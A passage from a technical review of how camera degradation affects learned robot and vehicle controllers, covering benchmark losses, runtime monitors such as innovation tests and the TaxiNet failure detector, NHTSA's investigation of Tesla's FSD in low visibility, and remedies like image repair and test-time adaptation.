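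The training data explain much of this. All the real-robot examples came from one fixed camera orientation, so the robot had never learned from any other. When Xie and colleagues increased the number of training environments in simulation from 5 to 100, the largest loss from any factor fell from 40 percentage points to less than 10.

*LIBERO-Plus* applies the same approach to ten newer models and tests seven kinds of change. The table gives the average loss, calculated from the published results with each model weighted equally.

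| What changed | Average loss of success, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Camera view | 62 |
| Arm's starting pose | 60 |
| Image noise and blur | 40 |
| Object layout | 30 |
| Light | 30 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 |
| Background | 23 |

The small loss from new wording is misleading, because OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on one suite with no instruction at all. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, the model usually went for the original one, and its success rate dropped to nearly zero.

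How much a change in light harms performance depends on which cameras the robot uses. OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points from changes in light when it used both cameras, but a version without the wrist camera lost 27. Changes in light mostly affect the scene camera, while the close-up wrist view stays fairly stable. Changes in the scene camera's view caused larger losses, 37 points with both cameras and 79 without the wrist camera.

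Results for newer models only partly match this order. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0 succeeds in 61% of tests with a new starting pose and 66% of those with a new camera view, compared with 95% of those with new light. A new starting pose was one of the two worst problems in 2025, but the world-action model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 96% of tests with one. That model succeeds in only 61% of tests with a new camera view and 58% of those with a new object layout.

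Of the changes in *LIBERO-Plus*, a different camera view therefore seems the most harmful, though even this may reflect how little the camera moves in the training data.

### Severity levels have no common scale

A ranking of faults compares particular amounts of each. In *LIBERO-RIG*, the middle level means a 10° rotation for commands but 1 centimetre of noise for the arm's reported pose. If the gripper has to travel 20 centimetres and nothing corrects the error, rotating its command by 10° makes it miss by 3.5 centimetres, and a 20% error in the command's strength makes it miss by 4 centimetres. The pose noise at the same level has a standard deviation of only 1 centimetre in each direction.

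Cui and colleagues warn that their levels don't share a common scale, and they don't claim that the mild levels match the drift of real robots. They describe the order as similar at the two highest levels, but the worst fault is the scene camera's position at the middle level, the control rate at the next, and the direction of the commands at the highest.

Some comparisons hold over a wide range of error sizes. With five times as much noise in the reported pose, the eight models still succeeded in about 90% of attempts on average, twice their success rate when the scene camera was moved a moderate amount. The noise would have to be much stronger than any tested to do more harm than moving the camera that far.

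Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, show how easily the choice of disturbance levels can change which disturbances rank as most harmful. They tested one model, GR00T N1.5, in 1,040 simulated runs of four long household tasks. They paired each disturbed run with an undisturbed one that had the same starting conditions and random numbers, so differences between the two came from the disturbance. The model succeeded in 73.8% of the undisturbed runs. The table gives the drop in success rate, in percentage points, at each level.

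| What changed | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur in all camera images | 18.8 | 51.3 | 73.8 |
| Robot's base, typically moved by 2, 5 or 10 cm and turned by as many degrees | 7.5 | 15.0 | 26.3 |
| Scene camera's orientation, by up to 2°, 6° or 10° | 0 | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| Light, dimmed to 80%, 60% or 40% | 1.2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

Blur did the most harm in Wang and colleagues' tests, whereas in *LIBERO-Plus* noise and blur did less harm than a new camera view. The two studies used different models, tasks and amounts of blur. Wang and colleagues' mild blur did less harm than a strong movement of the base, so blur would not have ranked worst if they had labelled that level "strong".

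An average loss can also hide large effects. The mild change in camera orientation caused no net loss, but it turned four of the 80 runs from successes into failures and four from failures into successes. Disturbances with equal losses can also cause different kinds of failure. Mild blur and the medium camera change both caused a loss of 18.8 points, but among the runs that failed because of the disturbance, 36% of those with blur failed before completing the first stage, compared with 19% of those with the camera change.

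The order can also reverse within a single experiment. Wibowo and colleagues re-analysed results from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark for policies that learn by trial and error. They grouped the test conditions into changes in static appearance, moving backgrounds or lights, and changes in the camera's view. The table gives the success rates of three methods with a simulated robot hand.

| Method | Training conditions | New colours: easy, hard | Moving background or light: easy, hard | New camera view: easy, hard |
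|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86% | 65%, 60% | 66%, 56% | 71%, 16% |
| SGQN | 89% | 62%, 32% | 66%, 32% | 73%, 51% |
| VRL3 | 90% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 1% | 61%, 22% |

For PIE-G, a new camera view did the least harm at the easy setting and by far the most at the hard one. For VRL3, new colours alone caused complete failure, so changes in appearance aren't always superficial. Wibowo and colleagues read the training success rates off published graphs, so the losses are approximate. The reversals also appear in the published test scores, so they don't depend on these estimates.

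### Rare severe faults and common mild ones

A severe fault that almost never happens can cause fewer failures than a mild one that happens every day. The number of extra failures is

number of tasks × share of tasks affected × loss of success when affected.

The following example uses the losses from *LIBERO-RIG* at the middle level, but the shares of tasks affected are invented.

| Fault | Loss of success | Share of tasks affected (invented) | Extra failures per 1,000 tasks |
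|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved | 48.4 points | 0.5% | 2.4 |
| Robot's base moved | 24.0 points | 2% | 4.8 |
| Wrist camera's mount twisted | 4.2 points | 20% | 8.4 |

This order is the reverse of the benchmark's. The scene camera would again cause the most failures if it moved in more than about 1.7% of tasks.

The share of tasks a fault affects depends partly on how soon somebody repairs it, so severe faults may affect fewer tasks than mild ones because they are noticed sooner. If a robot suddenly fails half its tasks, its operator will probably look for the cause that day. A drop in success rate from 93% to 89% can go unnoticed for months, because detecting it reliably takes several hundred attempts under each condition.

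Overall benchmark scores also weight some faults more than others, but these weights are unrelated to how often the faults happen. According to *DIVA* (2026), *LIBERO-Plus* contains 1,599 tests of camera view and 1,076 of background, so an average over all 10,030 tests gives camera view about one and a half times the weight of background. A team whose cameras are bolted in place but whose robots work in many rooms would need different weights.

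These calculations weight all failures equally. In LIBERO, an arm that runs out of time counts the same as one that knocks an object off the table, although an operator would care much more about some failures than others. None of these benchmarks measures how often each fault occurs in real use, so an engineer can't decide from them alone which fault to fix first.

### From robot arms to vehicles

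The results for delay may transfer least well to cars and aircraft. LIBERO's objects stay still unless the arm touches them, so the arm can stop and wait for a current image. A car travelling at 20 metres per second can't do this, and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

Camera movements also differ in size. A camera on a stand beside a table can easily end up 20° from its original position, but one bolted behind a windscreen probably moves much less. Even a small twist can matter for a vehicle because it acts as a lasting heading bias, which would make TaxiNet's aircraft settle off the centreline. A success rate over short tasks might not reveal this error, but a limit on distance from the line would.

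Changes in light could matter more for vehicles than tests on robot arms suggest. Many arms have a wrist camera, which protects them from these changes because it stays within centimetres of the object. TaxiNet has no second, close-up view, and its results at night depended on which runway markings the darkness hid.

A delivery robot on a fixed route sees much the same scene every day, as an arm in LIBERO does, so memorised positions could help it. But they could mislead a car on an unfamiliar road.

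Wibowo and colleagues include driving results from RL-ViGen, in which seven methods learned to drive on highways in CARLA. The testers then changed the weather and light, or moved the car to roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels. For six of the seven methods, scores fell more on the new roads than in the hardest weather. SRM, for example, scored about 92 in training, 45 in the hardest weather and 13 on the new roads.

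However, a roundabout also requires different steering from a highway, so the test doesn't isolate the harm done by unfamiliar images. Like the tests on arms, it also doesn't match the sizes of the changes it compares, so the hardest weather may be a larger or smaller change than the new roads.

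## Detecting that the camera can no longer be trusted

A machine that loses usable camera images can still stop or hand over control if something detects the loss in time. Engineers call a program that checks for this during operation a runtime monitor.

Ferreira and colleagues point out that conventional monitors rely on perception being correct. A typical one compares a robot's braking distance with a laser's reading of the distance to the nearest obstacle, and stops the robot if the margin is too small. This rule doesn't help when the distance reading itself may be wrong. Image classifiers output a confidence score with each answer, but according to the survey, they can be wrong with high confidence. TaxiNet outputs only two numbers, neither of which is a confidence score.

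A monitor therefore needs other evidence. It can test the image, compare the estimate with a prediction, or use examples of images that led to failure.

### Checks on the image

The simplest monitors compare a few measurements of each image with fixed limits. Two identical images in a row from a moving vehicle suggest that the camera has frozen. A patch that stays the same while the rest of the scene moves suggests dirt on the lens, and a large share of pixels at their maximum value suggests glare.

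A program can also estimate visibility from lane markings. Fog multiplies the contrast of an object at distance d by exp(−βd), so dividing the contrast of a marking 50 metres ahead by that of the same marking 10 metres ahead gives exp(−40β). If this ratio is 0.21, β is 0.039 per metre and the visibility is about 100 metres. The monitor can raise an alarm when the visibility falls below the vehicle's stopping distance. This method doesn't work on a road without markings, and it can't measure a fog bank that begins beyond the farther marking.

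Limits on measurements of the whole image also miss local problems. A car 60 metres ahead takes up about 0.13% of the image from a camera with a 50-degree field of view and 1,280 by 960 pixels. A small patch of glare could hide that car while the share of saturated pixels stays far below a 10% limit.

An out-of-distribution score is more general. It measures how much an image differs from the training images, whatever the reason. One common version takes the values f in a hidden layer of the network and calculates

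d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where μ is the mean of those values over the training images and Σ their covariance. If the layer has ten values with a bell-shaped distribution, d² averages 10 for images like those in training and exceeds 23.2 for only 1% of them. An engineer could set the alarm at that level.

At 25 images per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm every four seconds on average. The monitor could wait for several flagged images in a row before raising an alarm, but this helps less than one might expect, because consecutive images look alike and tend to get similar scores.

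The changes a monitor can detect also depend on which version of the picture it receives. TaxiNet's preprocessing gives every grid the same average brightness, so a monitor that receives the grid can't detect a uniform dimming. A monitor that receives the colour picture may raise alarms about real changes that are irrelevant to the steering, such as clouds, which change the picture's colours but hardly affect the grid.

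Deliberate manipulation is harder to detect than weather. Ferreira and colleagues expect adversarial images to fool general-purpose monitors, so a system that may face an attacker needs a monitor designed for that threat.

### Comparing a reading with its prediction

A system with a filter already calculates a second kind of evidence, the innovation, which is the difference between a measurement and the filter's prediction of it. The innovation test divides each innovation by its expected standard deviation and raises an alarm if the result is outside a limit such as ±3.

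For a single quantity, the expected variance is a²P + Q + R, where P is the variance of the estimate's error after the previous measurement, Q is the variance of the disturbances and R is the variance of the camera's noise. In the scalar example, a = 0.9, Q = R = 1 and the gain is 0.597. P equals the gain because R = 1, so the expected variance is 0.81 × 0.597 + 1 + 1 = 2.48 and the standard deviation is 1.58.

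Suppose a fault suddenly adds 3 to every reading, which is three times the standard deviation of the camera's noise. The first innovation has a larger standard deviation, 1.58, because it also includes the prediction's uncertainty, so the fault shifts it by 3 / 1.58, or 1.9 standard deviations. The filter then moves its estimate towards the false reading. This makes the next prediction wrong in the same direction, so the next innovation is smaller.

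| Image after the fault begins | Error that the fault adds to the estimate | Shift of the innovation, in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm at a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.79 | 1.90 | 14% |
| Second | 2.44 | 0.88 | 1.7% |
| Third | 2.68 | 0.51 | 0.7% |
| Fourth | 2.76 | 0.38 | 0.5% |
| Much later | 2.81 | 0.30 | 0.4% |
| No fault | 0 | 0 | 0.3% |

The chance of at least one alarm in the first five images is about 16%. After that, the monitor raises alarms hardly more often than it would with a healthy camera, although the estimate is still wrong by 2.8. Lowering the limit to two would raise the chance of an alarm on the first image to 46%, but a healthy camera would then trigger a false alarm on one in every 22 images.

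Averaging many innovations can reveal what remains of the fault. A shift of 0.30 standard deviations becomes three standard deviations of the average after about 100 images. But a slightly wrong motion model can shift the average by as much, and the test can't distinguish this error from a camera fault. When a = 1, as it is for TaxiNet's cross-track position, the shift fades to zero and averaging doesn't help.

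The test detects an increase in random noise much better. When the noise variance increases from 1 to 5, the share of innovations beyond the limit rises from 0.3% to 9%. An engineer can also add up the squares of the last 20 normalised innovations. With a healthy camera, this sum averages 20 and exceeds 37.6 only 1% of the time. The noisier camera raises the average to 63, while the long-standing bias of 3 raises it only to 21.8.

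The innovation test is best at detecting errors that feedback already averages out, and weak against lasting bias, which does more harm. Once a filter had adjusted to the one-sided heading errors that Watson and colleagues found in dark images, the test would have had little to detect.

### Slow drift and patient attackers

A bias that builds up slowly doesn't even produce the large first innovation. If the same error of 3 grows evenly over 60 images, the innovation never shifts by more than 0.34 standard deviations. Dirt gradually collecting on the lens or light fading at dusk could cause such a drift.

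An attacker can take advantage of this deliberately. Suppose the attacker knows a and K and adds just enough to each reading to shift every innovation by half a standard deviation. The estimate's error then approaches

0.597 × 0.79 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.7,

which is more than the sudden fault achieves, while the alarm rate rises only from 0.3% to 0.6%. With a = 1, the error would keep growing for as long as the attack lasted. The attacker doesn't need to know what the camera's readings are, because the required additions follow from a and K alone.

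A lower limit would slow the attacker but cause more false alarms. The stealthy attacks that Khazraei and colleagues describe are even harder to detect, because the falsified readings match the motion of a machine working normally.

### A detector trained on closed-loop failures

Chakraborty and colleagues built a monitor for TaxiNet that estimates from a single picture whether an aircraft that receives that picture will leave the runway.

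They first had to find out which pictures lead to that outcome. For each combination of position, heading, time of day and cloud, they calculated the value

V = the smallest value of l over the next ten seconds,

where l is the distance to the runway's edge, which becomes negative outside it. If V is zero or less, TaxiNet will steer the aircraft off the runway within ten seconds. The set of all such states is the backward reachable tube. The researchers trained a neural network to approximate V from about a million rendered pictures and TaxiNet's response to each. The whole calculation took around 15 hours, compared with an estimated 70 days to simulate a million runs one by one.

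They then labelled pictures from inside the tube as failures and the rest as safe, and trained an image classifier on 240,000 of them from three runways, in the morning and at night. They tested it in evening conditions on the same three runways and two new ones.

The classifier outputs a probability of failure, so the alarm needs a threshold. The obvious choice is 50%. The researchers also set a lower threshold, 1.9%, using conformal prediction, the method that Dixit and colleagues used to enlarge boxes around chairs. They chose it so that at least 99.5% of new failure pictures would trigger an alarm, provided that those pictures come from the same distribution as the calibration pictures.

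The table gives the results under clear evening skies. "Failures caught" is the share of failure pictures that triggered an alarm.

| Airport | Runway used in training | Failures caught, 50% threshold | Correct overall, 50% threshold | Failures caught, strict threshold | Correct overall, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 98.8% | 95.3% | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 99.4% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
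| Eielson | Yes | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Newark | No | 95.3% | 94.9% | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| San Francisco | No | 99.4% | 84.8% | 99.9% | 72.3% |

The detector missed few failures even on unfamiliar runways, but it raised many false alarms there. With the strict threshold, it misclassified 28% of the pictures at San Francisco, and nearly all of these errors were false alarms. Adding pictures from the test conditions to the calibration set raised the average share of failures caught across all runways and both skies from 99.2% to 99.5%, but lowered overall accuracy from 89.8% to 87.3%.

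The 99.5% target did not strictly apply to these tests, because the calibration set contained no evening pictures. The detector fell short of the target in three of the six tests on familiar runways across clear and overcast skies.

Most misses came from states close to the boundary of the tube, where two nearly identical pictures can have different outcomes. As the aircraft moves on towards the edge, a later picture may still trigger the alarm, though with less time left. The misses on one test runway are more worrying, because a learned monitor can have the same gaps in its training data as the network it is meant to check. The runway's yellow lines confused TaxiNet. No training runway had yellow lines, so the detector did not predict those failures well.

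The detector's labels also depend on TaxiNet's errors, the steering law and the taxiing speed, so engineers who change any of these would have to recalculate the labels. All the pictures came from a simulator, whose evening light may differ from real evening light.

### Unusual images and harmful ones

Chakraborty and colleagues compared their failure labels with simpler ways of deciding which images are dangerous. The first was to mark an image as a failure whenever TaxiNet's error on it exceeded a threshold. This marked some states from which the aircraft taxied safely, and passed others from which a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem.

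The harm an estimation error does depends on its direction, how long it lasts and how much room the aircraft has. If the aircraft is 5 metres from the centreline and the network estimates 7, the aircraft just steers back more sharply. If it is near the edge of the runway with its nose pointing outwards, even a small error in the wrong direction can take it off the runway.

They also trained five copies of TaxiNet from different random starting weights and marked an image as a failure when the copies disagreed. All five copies agreed on a wrong answer for some dangerous states, while the copies disagreed on some harmless states near the middle of the range. Copies that learn from the same pictures can easily share a mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

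A third method, SCOD, calculates how small changes to a network's weights would alter its output for a given image. It marks the image as unusual if the pattern differs from those for the training images. SCOD matched the real failures better than the first two methods but still did poorly over about half of the range of states. The paper shows these comparisons as maps of the states, without false-alarm rates to compare with the detector's.

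Unusual images can even help the network. Darkness hid the side marking that misled TaxiNet in the morning, and at some airports, lights along the centreline also helped it at night. The trained detector correctly raised no alarm for a night picture of one runway with these lights on, although it did for a similar daytime picture.

Out-of-distribution scores are still useful when a team can't produce failure labels because it has no simulator or doesn't know which failures to expect. An unfamiliar image is at least a reason for caution. Ferreira and colleagues argue that engineers should judge any monitor by how well it detects wrong outputs, whatever the inputs look like. For a machine in closed loop, the TaxiNet results support a stricter test of whether the monitor predicts that the machine will fail.

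### Warning time

A correct alarm can still come too late to prevent a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react, the average that Sato and colleagues used, covers 75 metres before braking. Stopping at 6 metres per second squared takes another 75 metres. The alarm must sound at least 150 metres from the obstacle, five seconds before the car would reach it at its initial speed. If it sounds at 100 metres, the car still hits the obstacle at 24 metres per second, and at 60 metres the driver has no time to brake.

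A monitor can make fewer errors by waiting for more images, but this leaves less time to act on its warning. Averaging 100 innovations would reveal a lasting bias, but collecting them takes more than three seconds at 30 images per second. In that time the car covers 100 of its 150 metres. An earlier, less reliable alarm may prevent more crashes, as long as drivers don't learn to ignore it.

The warning time needed also depends on how the aircraft responds to the alarm. Chakraborty and colleagues tested a response in which each flagged picture slowed the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second. At the 25 pictures per second that their system could process, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. The labels cover only the next ten seconds, so the aircraft may still be moving when it reaches the edge.

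Even so, the response reduced the share of states from which the aircraft left the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%, a drop of 42%. No detector could have prevented all the remaining failures, because an aircraft that starts very close to the edge can't turn away in time.

### The federal investigation of Tesla's monitor

At least one monitor that runs on millions of cars has been used in real fog and glare. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, includes what the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), calls a degradation detection system. This system is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

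NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in which a Tesla had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists about 2.4 million vehicles as concerned. The agency described the problem broadly, saying that the system's controls failed to react appropriately to reduced visibility. It sent Tesla its first questions on 5 November, in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024).

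On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, narrows the problem to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

Tesla developed this monitor when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the monitor the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

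In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. NHTSA's closing document for the preliminary evaluation (2026) adds that Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. It would not necessarily have prevented those three, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver has time to respond.

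The nine crashes also don't show how often the monitor fails. If it warns a driver in fog and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to report, so NHTSA's count leaves out these successes. The count may also miss some failures. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

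An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. It is not a finding of a defect. NHTSA's documents say that the data "raise concerns" and refer to an "alleged defect". The 3.2 million figure counts vehicles with the system, not vehicles found to be faulty.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

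Jalopnik quotes two reasons that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given for dropping radar. He wrote that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. He also argued that because humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution.

Whether radar adds noise depends on how the software weights it. Suppose the camera's error variance is 1 and the radar's is 4, and their errors are independent. If engineers wrongly give both equal weight, the combined variance is 1.25, which is worse than the camera alone. With the right weights it is 0.8. Musk's first argument can therefore hold for a particular design, but it doesn't imply that radar can never help. Jalopnik objects that glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar.

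The comparison with human drivers omits that a person blinded by the sun usually knows it and slows down. To do the same, a camera-only car needs a monitor that reliably detects when its cameras are impaired, and NHTSA is investigating this detection.

In April 2025 Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability. According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla says this eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Working from raw sensor values could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not recover detail lost to saturated pixels, dust or fog.

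Tesla's broader argument rests on crash rates. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives Tesla's figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 699,000 for the average US driver. That is seven to eight times as far, but only 2.4 to 2.7 times as far as Teslas driven manually with active safety features, which go about 2.1 million miles.

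Even the smaller figure would be a considerable benefit, but it comes from a supervised system, so it partly reflects drivers' interventions. It also combines all driving conditions, and an average over mostly clear miles could hide poor performance in fog, as TaxiNet's overall accuracy hid its poor performance in the dark.

### The questions of July 2026

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered questions on 2 July 2026. The letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), treats warning time as a chain of separate delays. It asks how long the system takes

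- to recognise an obscured view after the obscurity first appears,
- to decide whether to stay engaged,
- to alert the driver, and
- to disengage after the alert.

A monitor can lose the driver's five seconds at any of these points, even if its detection is accurate.

The agency also wants the counts needed to assess a monitor. For both the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it asks how many times the system correctly raised an alarm, raised a false alarm, missed a failure or correctly raised no alarm. It also asks how many training examples contained fog, glare or dust. Without the alarm counts, nobody can tell whether Tesla's update catches more failures or only raises more alarms. Chakraborty and colleagues published comparable figures for their TaxiNet detector.

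A car that brakes for fog that isn't there annoys its driver and may surprise the driver behind. NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce such false detections, and whether the changes caused the system to miss more real cases.

The form of the alert also matters. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks for the reasons for these changes and any tests of their effect on drivers. A driver who isn't looking at the screen can miss a silent alert, though a gentler alert might be sensible if most alarms were false.

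Tesla had given NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which could bear directly on the choice of sensors. The agency considers it particularly relevant to the changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision alone. The letter requests the internal messages and test records behind the document but doesn't describe its contents, and the title alone proves little.

NHTSA also lists 15 public statements and asks whether each matches what the system can do, including a Tesla post that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions and a reply by Musk that it can operate in all conditions. But KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that Tesla describes FSD as an assistance system that requires drivers to pay attention and intervene if needed. Drivers who trust the system in fog are likely to react later, which affects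 how much warning time they need. According to the letter, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

Tesla asked for more time on some of its answers, which were due on 12 August, and NHTSA agreed on 6 August, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis, and its timeline shows no recall over reduced visibility.

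## Keeping control when camera input degrades

Once a machine detects that its cameras are impaired, it still needs a better input, a better interpretation of the input it has, or a safer way to move. Engineers can modify the camera, the image, the model, the controller or the vehicle as a whole. Only changing the camera or its settings, using another sensor or moving to a better viewpoint adds information about the scene. The other remedies make better use of what the image already contains.

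### Camera settings chosen for the network

*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) replaces automatic exposure with settings chosen based on the network's confidence. Its system, Lens, photographs a scene with several combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, runs the unmodified network on each picture and keeps the one with the highest confidence score.

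The tests covered 27 combinations with twelve image classifiers, using pictures shown on a screen and objects that give off no light. The table gives the classifiers' average accuracy.

| How the settings were chosen | Pictures on a screen | Unlit objects |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Best single setting for all pictures | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture | 95.4% | 77.3% |

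Lens gained about 26 percentage points over automatic exposure on both sets. On the unlit objects, one fixed setting did almost as well, but the researchers picked it using the test results, which an engineer wouldn't have in advance.

The main drawback is the delay. Taking all 27 pictures requires 2.41 seconds, while taking only the 18 with the shortest exposures requires 0.16 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 3.2 metres. Both figures include only exposure time, so changing settings and reading out the sensor could add to them. The 18-picture version is also less accurate in low light. With ResNet-18, a small classifier, it matched the full version's accuracy on screen pictures, but on unlit objects accuracy dropped from 34.6% to 25.1%.

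A network like TaxiNet outputs no confidence score, so Lens would need another measure of image quality. Even with a score, picking the most confident of 27 answers favours confident mistakes, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overconfidence. No camera setting can reveal a marking under snow. The tests used still pictures, so they don't show how much Lens would improve a machine's steering.

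### Repairing the image

A repair network turns a degraded picture into one that resembles the controller's training images. Sobolewski, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Autonomous Racing*, placed one in front of a controller that drives a simulated model car from camera images. Their best-performing design adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

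|h(y) − h(r(ŷ))|,

where y is a clean image, ŷ its corrupted version, r the repair network and h the controller. A repaired image can look slightly wrong at little cost, as long as it leads to the right command.

After training on darkness, speckle noise and rain, the repair network cut the typical cross-track error from 3.06 to 1.35 metres in darkness and from 2.26 to 1.39 metres in rain. The error also fell on clean images, from 1.55 to 1.24 metres, but a classical deblurring method raised the clean-image error to 2.96 metres. Sobolewski and colleagues note that repairing clean images can add artefacts and delay, and they propose switching the repair on only when a monitor detects a problem.

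In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several image-repair networks together with a router that selects one of them for each image. They tested this system, called ACO-MoE, on eight simulated tasks in which the images switched between rain, snow, haze, blur, noise, low light and compression, on average every five steps. The controller's average score was 769 with clean images, 562 with corrupted images and 730 with repaired images, so ACO-MoE recovered 81% of the loss.

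Recovery varied widely between tasks. Repair raised a running robot's score from 13 to 699, close to its clean score of 749. In a task where a robot finger spins an object, repair recovered only 6 of the 60 points lost.

The simulated version also blanks out everything except the robot and the objects in its task. When Fang and colleagues removed the training signal for this step, scores fell by 27 to 84% on seven of the eight tasks, so hiding the background accounted for much of the benefit. The step works when engineers know in advance which objects matter, but on a road it could remove a pedestrian from the image.

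On a real robot arm, ACO-MoE repaired the whole picture from both cameras before passing it to π0.5. In one test, software added motion blur that smeared each point over about a quarter of the image's height. The other test combined a dimmed room with digital noise. The table gives the number of successes in 20 attempts.

| Condition | Cube into box, no repair | Cube into box, repair | Cup onto coaster, no repair | Cup onto coaster, repair |
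|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Motion blur | 1 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| Dim room with noise | 0 | 18 | 0 | 15 |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. However, the researchers chose conditions that π0.5 couldn't handle, and it handled many others without repair. Rain, snow, haze, noise and compression changed the error in its planned joint positions by at most 8%, even at full strength. With artificial low light or switching corruptions, it succeeded in at least 8 of 10 attempts.

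Repairing the images added little delay. It took 1.3 milliseconds for both images on a graphics processor, while π0.5 took 116 milliseconds to plan. Even the complete image pipeline on the robot's computer took less than 10 milliseconds, well below the added delays of 75 milliseconds or more at which Khalil and Kwon's simulated car began to fail.

A more serious risk is that the repair network invents detail. Suppose fog is so thick that a runway with a centreline and one without produce the same picture. The network must then give the same output for both. If most of its training images contained a centreline, it will probably draw one, and the controller will receive a clear picture of a line that may not exist. Penalising wrong commands during training doesn't prevent this, because it favours the command that was right most often in the training data. A monitor should therefore check the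 original image, since the repaired one may look normal.

### Adapting the model during a task

A robot can also use movements its model planned before the image degraded. Vision-language-action models often plan more movements than they carry out before the next image. SmolVLA, for example, can plan 50 and carry out 8. If the next image is degraded, the robot can use the other 42, which were planned from a clear image.

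*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo et al., 2026) uses these leftover movements as a training target. Its method, SALT, adjusts 2,560 scaling factors inside SmolVLA so that the movements the model plans from the degraded image come closer to the leftover ones. The adjusted model then plans again, and the leftover movements from the new plan become the next target. Like a filter, SALT relies on an earlier prediction when an image is bad, but it uses that prediction to change how the model interprets later images.

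In simulation, the researchers added blur or fog partway through LIBERO's ten long tasks and left it on. SALT raised SmolVLA's success rate from 43.9% to 53.2%, compared with 71.5% with clean images. For GR00T N1.7, a larger model, SALT raised it from 58.7% to 66.0%, compared with 81.5% with clean images. In both models, SALT recovered about a third of the drop in success rate.

On a real arm running SmolVLA, the researchers turned off the lights, covered a camera with mesh, or added blur or fog in software. Across three tasks, SALT raised the number of completed attempts from 21 to 47 out of 240, but the arm still usually failed. Without any disruption, it completed half of its attempts.

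SALT needs a plan made from a good image. When the corruption was present from the start, success stayed at about 33% with or without adaptation. A robot switched on at dusk with a dirty lens would therefore gain almost nothing from SALT. The earlier plan also can't account for an object that somebody moves after the image degrades.

The updates are also slow. On a data-centre graphics processor, SmolVLA normally took 135 milliseconds to plan, but 559 with an update, and the robot waits for the result. This delay is usually acceptable for an arm beside a table, but a car at 20 metres per second would travel 11 metres in that time.

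To save time, SALT starts updating only after a sudden change in the model's internal image features. With GR00T N1.7, this trigger missed most cases of fog and motion blur. With SmolVLA, it caught about 91% of disruptions but also went off in about a quarter of undisturbed runs. These false alarms added time but hardly affected success.

### Retraining on scenes that matter for control

Standard augmentation trains a network on images altered either at random or to make the network's output as wrong as possible. But a large output error can be harmless. If TaxiNet's cross-track reading is 1 metre too high and its heading reading is 1.7 degrees too low, the two errors cancel in the steering law and the aircraft still settles on the centreline. Training on an image that causes these errors does little for safety.

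Agarwal and Chinchali (2023), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, search for images that raise the cost of the resulting motion. Their controller plans several steps ahead, and they calculate how strongly its cost J responds to errors in the state estimate x̂. By the chain rule, a small change δ to the image changes the cost by roughly

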